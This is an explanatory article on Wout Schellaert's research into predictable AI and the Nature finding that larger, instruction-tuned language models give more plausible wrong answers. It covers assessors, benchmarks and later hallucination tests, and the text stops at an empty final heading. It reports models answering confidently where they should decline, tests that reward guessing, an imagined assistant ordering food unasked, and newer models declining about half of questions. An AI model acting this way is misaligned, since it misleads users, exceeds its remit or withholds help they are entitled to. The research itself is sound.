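# Wout Schellaert on predictable AI and the reliability of larger language models

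## Who Wout Schellaert is and what he set out to answer

Wout Schellaert is a computer scientist who studies how to predict where artificial intelligence systems will succeed and where they will fail. Much of his work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He has written nearly all of it with others, chiefly José Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed of the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou, Casares and thirteen colleagues, including Schellaert, argued that predictability should take priority over performance. A year later, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that newer models answered more questions correctly but also gave plausible wrong answers where earlier ones had given no answer.

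### From Ghent to the European AI Office

Schellaert took his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Ghent University in Belgium, then moved to Valencia for doctoral research. An old personal page of his lists his subject as "AI Evaluation & Testing". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), at the University of Cambridge, describes it more narrowly as the anticipation of AI capabilities. He worked with the centre on three projects: Kinds of Intelligence; RECOG-AI, which received funding from the American defence research agency DARPA; and AnimalAI, which tests AI systems on tasks from the study of animal minds. According to LCFI and the OECD's speaker page, *Wout Schellaert*, he advises companies and policy-making bodies on evaluation, though neither source names any. He is first author of a 2025 journal article, *Analysing the Predictability of Language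 Model Performance*, with Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo.

By February 2026 he was on the staff of the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. According to the Commission's page *European AI Office*, the office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models and can evaluate such models and apply sanctions. *New paper in Science* (2026), a notice on the Commission's Knowledge4Policy website, lists him without a job title among nine AI Office staff who wrote an article, in a personal capacity, on how to learn enough about a model's risks without overburdening the people who must test it. LCFI and the OECD both list him as a PhD student, and it is uncertain whether he has since finished the doctorate.

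Schellaert explained his reasons for the work in an undated reply on the Future of Life Institute's page *Wout Schellaert*. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks researchers why they care about "AI existential safety", the prevention of AI disasters that would threaten humanity as a whole. He wrote that AI will radically transform the world, for better or worse, and that he worries about an "apparent lack of societal control" over where it is going. He added that working close to the technology gives him a sense of responsibility and that he wants to help build the safeguards. In his view, before people deploy any kind of machine, they need grounds to expect that it will perform well in the situations it will encounter. Where safety is at stake, they must be confident that it will not fail catastrophically "or otherwise assume it will".

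The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. Schellaert does not say how much confidence is enough, and on a strict reading hardly any new machine would enter service. Even on a generous reading, though, researchers need evidence about the particular situations in which the system will be used, which a good general record does not provide.

### Why a better model can be harder to trust

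A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how texts tend to continue. The user types a *prompt*, and the model produces words to follow it. Developers have improved these programs in two ways. *Scaling up* means making a model more powerful with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), more training data and more computation. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 came in four sizes, from 350 million parameters to 175 billion, and the largest took roughly 490 times as much computation to train as the smallest. *Shaping up* means changing a trained model so that it follows requests. Developers may train it further on instructions paired with good replies, reward it for replies that human raters prefer, or filter its output. Meta's LLaMA-2-70b and LLaMA-2-70b-chat have the same number of parameters and learned from the same amount of text, but Meta shaped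 up only the chat version. LLaMA-2-70b is a *raw model*, which may well continue a question with text that clearly isn't an answer.

Researchers compare models using a *benchmark*, a set of test questions or tasks with some way of marking the answers. Each question or task is an *instance*. The result is usually an average score, most often the percentage of instances the model gets right.

Zhou and colleagues open the *Nature* paper with an example of how a model's average performance can improve while its users end up worse off. Early language models failed at sums as simple as "20 + 183". This did little harm, because they were so obviously bad at arithmetic that nobody relied on them for it. A few generations later, after much scaling up and shaping up, models could add numbers of 50 digits or more. People then had reason to use them as calculators, for instance to convert units of measurement,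 but such a model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

People would assume that a machine that can add 50-digit numbers can also add 3913 and 92, so the user had good reason not to expect this failure. The user may then get the right answer by typing "3913 + 92 =". Even repeating the original request word for word can give a different result, because many models' settings include an element of chance. Given a sum of 100 digits, a model may produce a wrong number when it could have declined to answer. Zhou and colleagues partly blame developers for this, since some had set out to build models that are "never evasive".

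The addition example is dated, since the newest models in the study are from 2023 and the researchers excluded systems that hand tasks to external tools such as calculators. But the argument is not limited to arithmetic. It applies wherever a system is good enough for people to use but they cannot tell which of its answers need checking. The early models were useless for addition but perfectly predictable, and the clear boundary that had protected users disappeared as later models became useful.

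An average score doesn't show this. Suppose three systems have the same score on a benchmark of 100 sums because each gets 80 right. The first solves the 80 shortest sums and gets the 20 longest wrong. After a little practice, its user knows where the limit is, gives it only the short sums, does the long ones some other way, and ends up with no errors. The second also makes 20 errors, but they fall on short sums as often as on long ones. Its user faces a one-in-five chance of error on every answer and has to check all 100. Since checking a sum takes about as long as doing it, the system saves no work. The third solves 80 sums and declines the other 20. Its user still has 20 sums to do but never acts on a wrong number.

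The average also depends on which sums the testers chose. The system with the clear limit would score 100% on a benchmark of only short sums and zero on one of only long sums. Each score is right for someone whose sums look like those in the test, so the relevant score depends on who the user is.

### Judging a system by what its users ask of it

Schellaert had taken up that matter before the *Nature* study, as first author of *Your Prompt is My Command* (Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2023). He and his colleagues asked what it means to call a system "general-purpose" when it does nothing until a person gives it a prompt. They submitted the paper in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and had in mind text generators such as GPT-3, image generators such as DALL-E and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The ten authors included a philosopher and a specialist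 in psychological testing. The paper is an argument about how to evaluate such systems and reports no experiments of its own.

Schellaert and colleagues preferred to see AI systems that people direct by prompting as cognitive extenders, a term from philosophy for tools that become part of how a person thinks, as a notebook can become part of someone's memory. They thought this suited such systems better than the view of generality AI researchers had often used, which was success across a wide range of tasks with the system working alone. Their example is Alice, who wants to know how many pieces of fruit she has. She can work it out with a notebook, with a notebook and a calculator, or with a language model, or she can take a photograph and ask a system that accepts images. Each option leaves her less mental work than the one before. But when a calculator gives an absurd result, Alice knows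 that she pressed a wrong key. When the image system gives one, the cause may be her wording, a limit in what the system can do, or a gap in its training data, and she can't easily tell which.

From this they drew a definition. A system has *human-centred generality* for a given person to the extent that the person can use it for a wide range of tasks that matter to them, with the commands that come naturally to them, and in a way that is effective for them. If a system is able to do something but the user cannot find the words that make it do so, then for that user it is not general. They also put the idea as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

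V(h, M) = Σ P(t | h) × P(p | t, h, M) × v(h, M, t, p)

V is the value of system M to person h. P(t | h) is the probability that this person needs task t, P(p | t, h, M) is the probability that they phrase it as prompt p when using this system, and v is what the person gains or loses from that combination of task and prompt. The sum runs over all tasks and prompts.

The addition example, with invented numbers, shows how much the middle term can matter. Suppose a system is always right when the user types a sum in symbols, but only half the time when the user writes it in words. Let a correct answer be worth 1 and a wrong one, which the user believes and acts on, be worth −2. A sum in words is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, and a sum in symbols is worth 1. Someone who writes 70% of their sums in words gets 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.05 per sum, and would do slightly better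 without the system. Someone who always types symbols gets 1. A benchmark with every sum in symbols would give the system a perfect score, which would be accurate only for the second person.

The term v covers a good deal more than right and wrong. Schellaert and colleagues followed a user through the whole process: deciding on a task, putting it into a prompt, waiting for the system to run, extracting and checking the result, using it, and finally revising their idea of what the system can do. In one of their examples a hungry user sends a photograph of the contents of her refrigerator and asks what she can make. She gets a recipe video, but the system also starts buying ingredients and ordering the finished dish from a restaurant, and she has to stop it. Next time, she decides, she will be more explicit about wanting the video. The paper breaks the process into these benefits and costs:

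| Element | What it means for the user | Depends mostly on |
|---|---|---|
| Service (benefit) | The worth of the answer, compared with doing the job oneself | Task |
| Reusability (benefit) | How often the same form of prompt will serve again | Task |
| Templating (cost) | Devising a form of prompt that should work | System |
| Wrapping and unwrapping (cost) | Putting the particulars into the prompt and picking the result out of the reply | System |
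| Validation (cost) | Checking that the result makes sense or fits the purpose | Task |
| Wrong or unsafe results (cost) | The consequences of using them | Task |
| Miscalibration (cost) | Misjudging a result because the system's stated confidence is off | System |
| User's training (cost) | Building and updating one's own idea of what the system can do | System |

These elements help explain why a system can be worth using for one job and a poor choice for another. A picture of an avocado-shaped chair, a well-known early product of DALL-E, is hard to make and easy to judge at a glance. The price of an item on sale is easy to work out without help, so there is little to gain from using a system. With the dose of a prescribed drug, the harm from an error may outweigh everything else. Schellaert and colleagues also pointed to earlier work, led by their co-author Pablo Casares, which showed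 that the effort of using a system can exceed the benefit even when its output is about as good as what users would have produced themselves.

The person in the formula also changes. Users had already found that asking a model to show its work improved its arithmetic, and that adding "Yo be real" to a prompt could get it to indicate when it had no answer. Some were switching from their native language to one that the models handled better. Developers were also adjusting the models to users' feedback. A measurement of how well a person and a model work together can therefore go out of date when either changes.

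An obvious practical objection is that evaluators seldom know how often each person needs each task or how that person would phrase it. Schellaert and colleagues accept that using a fixed set of tasks and prompts, or averaging over a population, can still make sense. They hope their formula will at least lead evaluators to state which population they chose. They also grant that tests without human participants are informative and comparatively cheap, but call them insufficient because they don't show which people, tasks and ways of interacting a system works for.

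A deeper difficulty is that V is also an average. It improves on the benchmark score because it gives weight to the user's own tasks and counts the effort of checking, so a system with scattered errors scores worse than one with a clear limit. But a person may know that a system is useful on balance and still not know whether to believe a particular answer. To decide, they rely on their own idea of which tasks are easy or hard for the system, and a failure at "Add 3913 and 92" undermines that idea. Researchers can measure how far it can be trusted. The 2023 paper had recommended testing systems with several wordings of what people would consider the same question, and for the *Nature* study Zhou and colleagues put every question to the models in fifteen wordings.

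## Did larger and more instructable models become less reliable?

The *Nature* study covers 32 models from 2020 to 2023. Ten belong to OpenAI's GPT family, ten to Meta's LLaMA family, and twelve to BLOOM, which came from the open scientific project BigScience. Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models exist in both a raw and a shaped-up version with the same initial training. Zhou and colleagues could see the effect of shaping up by comparing these versions, and the effect of scaling up by comparing models of different sizes.

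### How the study worked

The researchers assembled five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the most populous city within a given distance of another city | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
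| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
| Transforms | Rework a text, for instance by listing a patient's drugs alphabetically | 730 | Word count and amount of change needed |

To compare difficulty across such different tasks, they asked people to judge how hard the questions were. They then scored every question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to fail it. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores about 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92.

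The fifteen wordings of each question came from sources such as textbooks, exams and the internet. The researchers turned off randomness in the models' settings and collected about 4.2 million responses, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. *Avoidance* means any response that gives no answer, from an explicit refusal to text that nobody could read as an answer. In a second human study, people marked models' responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure.

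### More right answers and more wrong ones

As expected, the share of correct answers rose as developers made models larger and more instructable. The less familiar results concern the remaining failures.

*Difficulty concordance* is the degree to which a model succeeds on what people find easy and fails only on what they find hard. A model that solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it has perfect concordance. Nearly all the models did worse on harder questions, so people could partly predict where a model would fail from how hard a question seemed. But the models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions except in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. On average, the shaped-up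 models had lower concordance than the raw ones.

*Prudence*, the share of responses that are either correct or avoidant, was lower in the shaped-up models. Where raw models often produced text that didn't answer the question, shaped-up ones tended to give plausible wrong answers, and avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues call this tendency *ultracrepidarianism*, which means giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge, and measure it as the proportion of wrong answers among wrong and avoidant responses. Wrong answers also became considerably more common as raw models grew, so shaping up was not the only cause.

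An invented example shows how these measures can move in opposite directions. Of 100 questions, an old model gets 40 right, avoids 45 and gets 15 wrong. A new model gets 70 right, avoids 5 and gets 25 wrong. Accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, but prudence falls from 85% to 75%. Ultracrepidarianism rises from 25% (15 of the 60 questions the old model didn't get right) to 83% (25 of 30 for the new one).

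Avoidance would be most useful if it became more common as questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues found only weak and scattered signs of this, for example in the last three GPT models on anagrams, locality and science. In most cases the models kept answering as difficulty rose, and more of their answers were wrong. Users therefore had no range of difficulty in which they could rely on a model either to answer correctly or to decline.

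*Prompting stability*, the chance that a result stays the same when the question is worded differently, did improve. The researchers measured how likely a model that answered a question correctly was to be correct again on another randomly chosen wording, and how likely a response that was not correct was to be followed by another that was not. They averaged the two probabilities and rescaled the result so that 0 means no better than a coin toss. In another invented example, a model gets one question right in 12 of 15 wordings and a second question right in 3 of 15. Each probability is 0.68, which gives a stability of 36 out of 100.

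Shaped-up models were generally less sensitive to wording than raw ones, some of which could solve easy questions only when the prompt was carefully worded. Wording still had some effect at every level of difficulty, and a few wordings produced fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones. A user who adopted such a wording after seeing it work on a hard question could get worse answers to easy ones.

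People's checking did not make up for these failures. Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could tell were hard, and although they had the option to say they were unsure. They made this mistake rarely enough for checking to seem safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check.

### Whether "less reliable" is a fair description

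Many people would call the new model in the invented example more reliable. It gets 30 more questions right, and its answers are right 74% of the time (70 out of 95), against 73% for the old model (40 out of 55). Its ultracrepidarianism is much higher mainly because it avoids few questions. By the same measure, a model that got 98 questions right and the other two wrong would score 100%, the worst possible result.

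Which model is better for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with the old model, the new one avoids 40 fewer questions, and gives 30 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and no answer is worth 0, the user gains as long as each wrong answer does less than 3 units of harm. The new model is therefore better for answering pub quiz questions but worse for working out a drug dose, where an error can do serious harm.

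Zhou and colleagues use "reliable" in a narrower sense than accuracy, to mean that a model's errors follow a pattern people can understand and allow for. The failures on easy questions and the study of how people check answers support the title well in that sense, while the evidence from ultracrepidarianism is weaker. Even concordance needs careful interpretation, since a model that solves only the easiest questions and fails the rest has perfect concordance but is not very useful.

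It is also doubtful whether a raw model's unreadable output should count as prudence, even if gibberish does no harm because nobody acts on it. A model that produces gibberish because it cannot follow a request is showing incapacity, and its output would count as caution only if it avoided the questions it was going to get wrong. Avoidance hardly rose with difficulty, which suggests that it mostly did not. Zhou and colleagues partly answer this objection. They sorted the avoidant responses by type and found that in shaped-up models unreadable text was giving way to statements that the model did not know. They call this trend positive but inconsistent, and too small to offset the general loss of avoidance.

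The researchers also acknowledge limits to the study. Most participants were not experts, which raised the difficulty ratings on some benchmarks. The researchers had no data on how often people use each prompt wording in real life. They also left out systems that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, as most leading systems now do.

### What the researchers proposed

Zhou and colleagues suspect that these results follow from developers' goals. Developers wanted high benchmark scores, which a model can achieve by solving more hard questions without becoming reliable on easy ones. They also wanted models that looked diligent, so they often penalised hedged answers when shaping the models. The researchers suggest changing the training objective to reward difficulty concordance and penalise errors that people fail to notice. This would require large collections of human judgements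 about question difficulty and models' answers. Developers could also use these collections to train other AI systems to supervise a model and teach it when to decline. In medicine and other critical fields, they could add an explicit option to reject a question. The researchers did not test any of these remedies in the paper.

In AlphaGalileo's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), Schellaert said that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution", because people rely on models too much and cannot recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty. He called for a fundamental change in the design of general-purpose AI, especially for high-risk uses. The study supports his claim about supervision for ordinary users, but it offers much less evidence about specialists who check work in their own field.

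### What has changed in newer models

The first evidence about later models came from an informal document that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published alongside the paper. It collects failures by four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models reasoned for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer. The examples are hand-picked and the document gives no error rates, so they show only that the old kinds of failure still occurred in 2024.

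A year later, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published systematic figures in *AA-Omniscience*. They tested 36 models, without access to tools, on 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Their "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct. This is the same as ultracrepidarianism, except that the denominator also includes partly correct answers. Their main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only three models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. A model's general ability did not reliably predict how it did on the test.

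By October 2026 the picture had changed. That month the company launched a new version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, without the questions that had become too easy, so the newer models below faced a harder set. The published scores determine the other shares by simple arithmetic, rounded here:

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
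|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Gemini 4 Carbon contradicts the finding that as models improve, they give wrong answers where they used to avoid answering. It gives far more right answers than GPT-5 and about a tenth as many wrong ones. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the test, is closer to the old pattern because it still answers most of the questions it can't get right. But it makes fewer than half as many errors as GPT-5, an improvement that the hallucination rate barely reflects.

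Unlike in the *Nature* study, Jackson and colleagues told the models to answer only if confident and said that declining was better than being wrong, which makes these results more favourable. Few users write such instructions, so a model may be less cautious in everyday use.

A low hallucination rate can also come from incapacity, as with the raw models. On an earlier 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with only about a billion parameters. *Know2Guess* (2026) separated incapacity from caution by testing small models both on questions they should answer and on questions they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. The newer Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and fewer than 6% of those it should have answered. So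 a fairly small model can decline mostly the right questions, though Qwen3.5-9B still got only 48% of the answerable questions right.

Declining too many questions has also become a problem. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, whereas GPT-4 almost never avoided a question in the *Nature* study.

Wording also still matters, although newer and larger models are generally steadier. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gave models several closely related versions of the same instructions, some of them only reworded. GPT-5 was the most reliable model tested, yet its score fell by 18.3% when it had to handle the variations. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about things that do not exist. The models wrongly treated these things as real in 16% of cases when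 asked whether they existed, and in 33% when asked what they meant.

### Tests that reward guessing

Zhou and colleagues had blamed developers' pursuit of benchmark scores for part of the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, showed how this incentive operates in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also published in *Nature*. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

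They then tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice, compared the answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, but also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. The safer system would therefore rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will be marked. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining scores zero, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%, the same trade-off as in the invented example above. At that penalty, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had declined every question. They were still overconfident, even though Kalai and colleagues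 report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

The benchmarks of wrong and declined answers do not measure whether errors fall where people expect them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, came closer by asking whether a model's errors are at least consistent. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

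error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it chooses the same wrong option every time, and mostly variance if it picks a different option on each attempt. *Incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even while a model makes fewer errors overall.

Errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on tasks including science questions and programming. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but clearly more incoherent.

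As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. This partly agrees with the 2024 study, in that larger models can be better on average and still hard to predict. But it also points to improvement on easy questions, where Zhou and colleagues had found little. The comparison is loose because Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, and people may find different questions easy.

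Asking a model the same question again can expose inconsistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested relies on the same fact. Neither method catches an error that a model repeats every time, and repeated attempts are often impractical when the system acts in the world, because the first may be irreversible.

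## What it means for an AI system to be predictable

A failure does less harm when people can anticipate it. Zhou and colleagues built a research programme on this idea in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which they first posted in October 2023 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. They illustrate it with six imaginary self-driving cars. They use *validity* to mean how good an outcome is on a chosen measure, here whether the car reaches its destination safely. All six cars have an average validity of 62.5%. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, car B's on how foggy it is, and those of cars C and D on both. The failures of cars E and F follow no simple pattern in either.

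The cars, like the systems that each got 80 of 100 sums right, differ in how predictable their failures are. Car A's owner, unlike car E's, can look at a map and avoid the trips on which the car would fail. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, all else being equal, the more predictable system is preferable.

### How to measure unpredictability

A predictor, in this framework, takes a description of the instance, the system and the user, and gives a probability that the outcome will be valid. One way to mark its forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. A system's *unpredictability* is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a given family can reach. The family contains all predictors of some kind that stay within a fixed budget, such as a limit on computation,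 data or the number of features they may use. In slightly simplified notation:

Q(p, D, F_b) = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

D is the mix of instances i, systems s and users u, and p is the true probability of each outcome. F_b is the family of predictors with budget b, and p̂ is one of them. S is the loss, such as the squared gap, between p̂'s forecast of validity V and the actual outcome v. E is the expected value, or average, over the whole mix.

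Suppose, for illustration, that half of car A's journeys are on gentle roads, where it succeeds 95% of the time, and half are on winding roads, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Someone who knows only the average forecasts 62.5% for every trip and gets a Brier score of 0.234. Someone who also looks at the road forecasts 95% or 30% and gets 0.129. For car B, knowing the weather improves the forecasts, but knowing the road does not. Cars C and D need a predictor that can use two features, and for E and F no simple predictor does much better than forecasting the average.

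Chance sets a floor under the score. If a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, the best possible forecast is 0.7 every time, and its expected Brier score is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Some of the uncertainty in a prediction remains no matter how much data or computation is available. Researchers call this part *aleatoric* uncertainty, and they call the part that comes from the predictor's ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty.

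It is often hard to tell which of the two applies. Car E might fail whenever the sun is low, in which case a predictor given the sun's position would forecast its failures well. A low score therefore proves that a pattern exists, but there may be an undiscovered pattern even when the score is high.

The *validity envelope* turns these measurements into a rule for where to use a system. The user chooses a minimum average validity, ω, and a maximum prediction loss, σ, and the envelope is the largest part of the mix D that meets both limits. With ω = 0.95 and σ = 0.05, car A's envelope is the gentle roads, where its validity is 0.95 and the loss is 0.0475. A car that fails on winding roads can still be useful if its owner keeps it off them. But because both limits apply to averages, lowering ω to 0.9 would expand the envelope to include a few winding journeys, on most of which the car fails.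 Where a single failure could be catastrophic, users would need a stricter definition.

### What a predictor does not have to predict

An AI system can be predictable without anyone foreseeing exactly what it will do. Passengers do not need to know every turn the car will take. Someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech may even want to be surprised by the wording, but still want to know whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offence and persuade the audience.

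It can also be easy to predict what a system will output but hard to predict whether that output will be valid. Zhou and colleagues imagine a classifier that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. If it sends every complaint to the fourth department, anyone can predict and explain its output. It is correct for the 15% of complaints that belong there, but a predictor could identify those complaints only by learning to sort them, which was the classifier's job. Making a system simpler therefore does not guarantee that people can tell when it will be right.

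Explanations usually come after a failure and may not help predict the next one. The owner of a delivery robot may find out why one parcel went missing and still not know which parcel will go missing next. A model's confidence in its own answer is closer to what Zhou and colleagues mean by predictability, because it is a forecast of success. They treat it as one of three possible sources of such forecasts, alongside people and separate predictive models.

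### People, the system itself, or an assessor

People predict how an AI system will perform whenever they decide that a question is not worth asking it. They often predict badly, and the *Nature* study found that they also miss many wrong answers after seeing them. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to forecast an AI system's success. One mistake on a question that seemed easy made participants distrust the system, and one success on a question that seemed hard made them trust it too much, though neither result revealed much about its abilities. The participants' average Brier score was about 0.25, the same score a person would get by answering "50%" to everything. A well-calibrated predictor, one whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, would score 0.15.

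A language model assigns probabilities to the words it produces, and these can be used to estimate whether its answer is right. The estimates can be good, but training on human feedback can make them considerably worse. The user also has to run the model to get them, which costs money and makes them of little use for deciding whether to let a system act in the first place. Zhou and colleagues add that a model's goals can conflict when it must both perform well and forecast its own performance.

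An *assessor* is a separate model that predicts how a system will score on a given instance. It learns from the record of which test questions the system got right and wrong, information that evaluators usually reduce to an average. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed introduced the idea in *Training on the Test Set* (2022) and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor.

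An assessor can make predictions before the system runs, and it can learn from the results of many systems. Developers can also build separate assessors for correctness, safety or cost. Sometimes a few features are enough to make useful predictions. In a competition where AI agents had to find rewards in a virtual arena, forecasts based on the overall success rate had a Brier score of 0.248, where lower is better. Forecasts based on each agent's own success rate scored 0.176, and a model that also used the reward's size, distance and position scored 0.154.

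A new system has no test record from which to predict its performance. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, propose a way to avoid testing each new language model on thousands of questions. They train a generic assessor on the results of many earlier models, so that it learns how a model's results on a small reference set relate to its results elsewhere. Testers then give the new model only the reference set, and the assessor predicts its results on other questions.

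### Rejecting requests before GPT-3 sees them

The first test of assessors on language models was in *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022), which lists Schellaert last of five authors. It used 119 data-wrangling tasks, which involve putting dates, names, addresses and other entries into a uniform format. Each prompt gave the model up to ten worked examples and then a new entry to convert. The assessor was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. Its inputs were the identity of the model that would answer and 54 simple facts about each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether it contained digits or an "@" sign. It was trained on about 194,000 results from four GPT-3 models and 22 Google models.

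The researchers then told the assessor to reject any request to GPT-3 that it gave less than a 1% chance of success. Scaled to 1,000 requests, their results come to:

| | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 answers everything | 552 | 448 | 55.2% |
| Assessor first rejects 215 requests | 543 | 242 | 69.2% |

The user avoids 206 wrong answers, 46% of the total, and loses only 9 right ones. Computation also falls by about a fifth, because the assessor needs only about 1,450 simple comparisons per request, a tiny fraction of the work GPT-3 does.

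The remaining answers still need checking, since almost a third are wrong. A higher threshold would remove more errors, but also more right answers. The assessor gave each request it rejected less than a 1% chance of success, but GPT-3 got about 4% of them right.

GPT-3's own probabilities were slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.110 against the assessor's 0.135. Much of the gap came from calibration, which researchers can often correct afterwards. But using GPT-3's estimates would have meant running it on all 1,000 requests, including those it had no real chance of getting right.

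This was a favourable case for an assessor. GPT-3 did far better with ten worked examples than with one, and the assessor could detect the number of examples from the prompt. The test requests were not in the assessor's training data, but they came from the same collection of tasks.

### PredictaBoard: scoring a model together with its assessor

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), which lists Schellaert last of seven authors, introduces a benchmark that ranks pairs of a language model and an assessor. The user chooses an error tolerance, such as 20%. The assessor then accepts the questions it considers the model most likely to answer correctly. The pair's score is the largest share of all questions that the assessor can accept while the model's error rate on them stays within the tolerance.

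Suppose an assessor ranks ten questions from most to least likely to be answered correctly, and the model gets the first four right, the fifth wrong, the sixth right, and only one of the last four right. At a 20% error tolerance, the pair can accept six questions, because one error in six is about 17%. At 10%, it can accept only four. A better assessor would have ranked the sixth question ahead of the fifth, and the pair could have accepted five questions at 10% with the same model.

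Assessors on PredictaBoard may use a model's internal activity as it processes a question, but not its answer. One reason is that models can learn to produce convincing wrong answers, which could mislead an assessor as they mislead people. The rule also avoids using computation on answers that would fail.

In their first results, Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 models with 12 simple assessors. The assessors trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and predicted whether the model would answer the remaining questions correctly. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Most of the 492 pairs scored near 0.5, little better than guessing, and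 the best reached about 0.7. The data-wrangling assessor had reached 0.92 on the GPT-3 requests.

The best pairs did well at a 20% tolerance, largely because the best model already got 75% of the questions right and its assessor had few errors to find. At 10%, the share of questions they could accept fell sharply, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. These low tolerances matter most in high-risk uses. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, so the best pair for a casual user might not be the best for a hospital.

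It is unclear how much of this failure is due to the assessors and how much to the models. Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at the most surprising results from one leading pair of assessor and model, which used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The assessor was most overconfident about short questions, many of which looked straightforward, and most underconfident about very long ones, many of them on law or engineering. The researchers considered these forecasts reasonable and blamed the model for failing where nobody would expect it to. Their explanation fits the *Nature* study's finding that models fail on easy questions, but it rests on only ten examples.

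### Should predictability come before performance?

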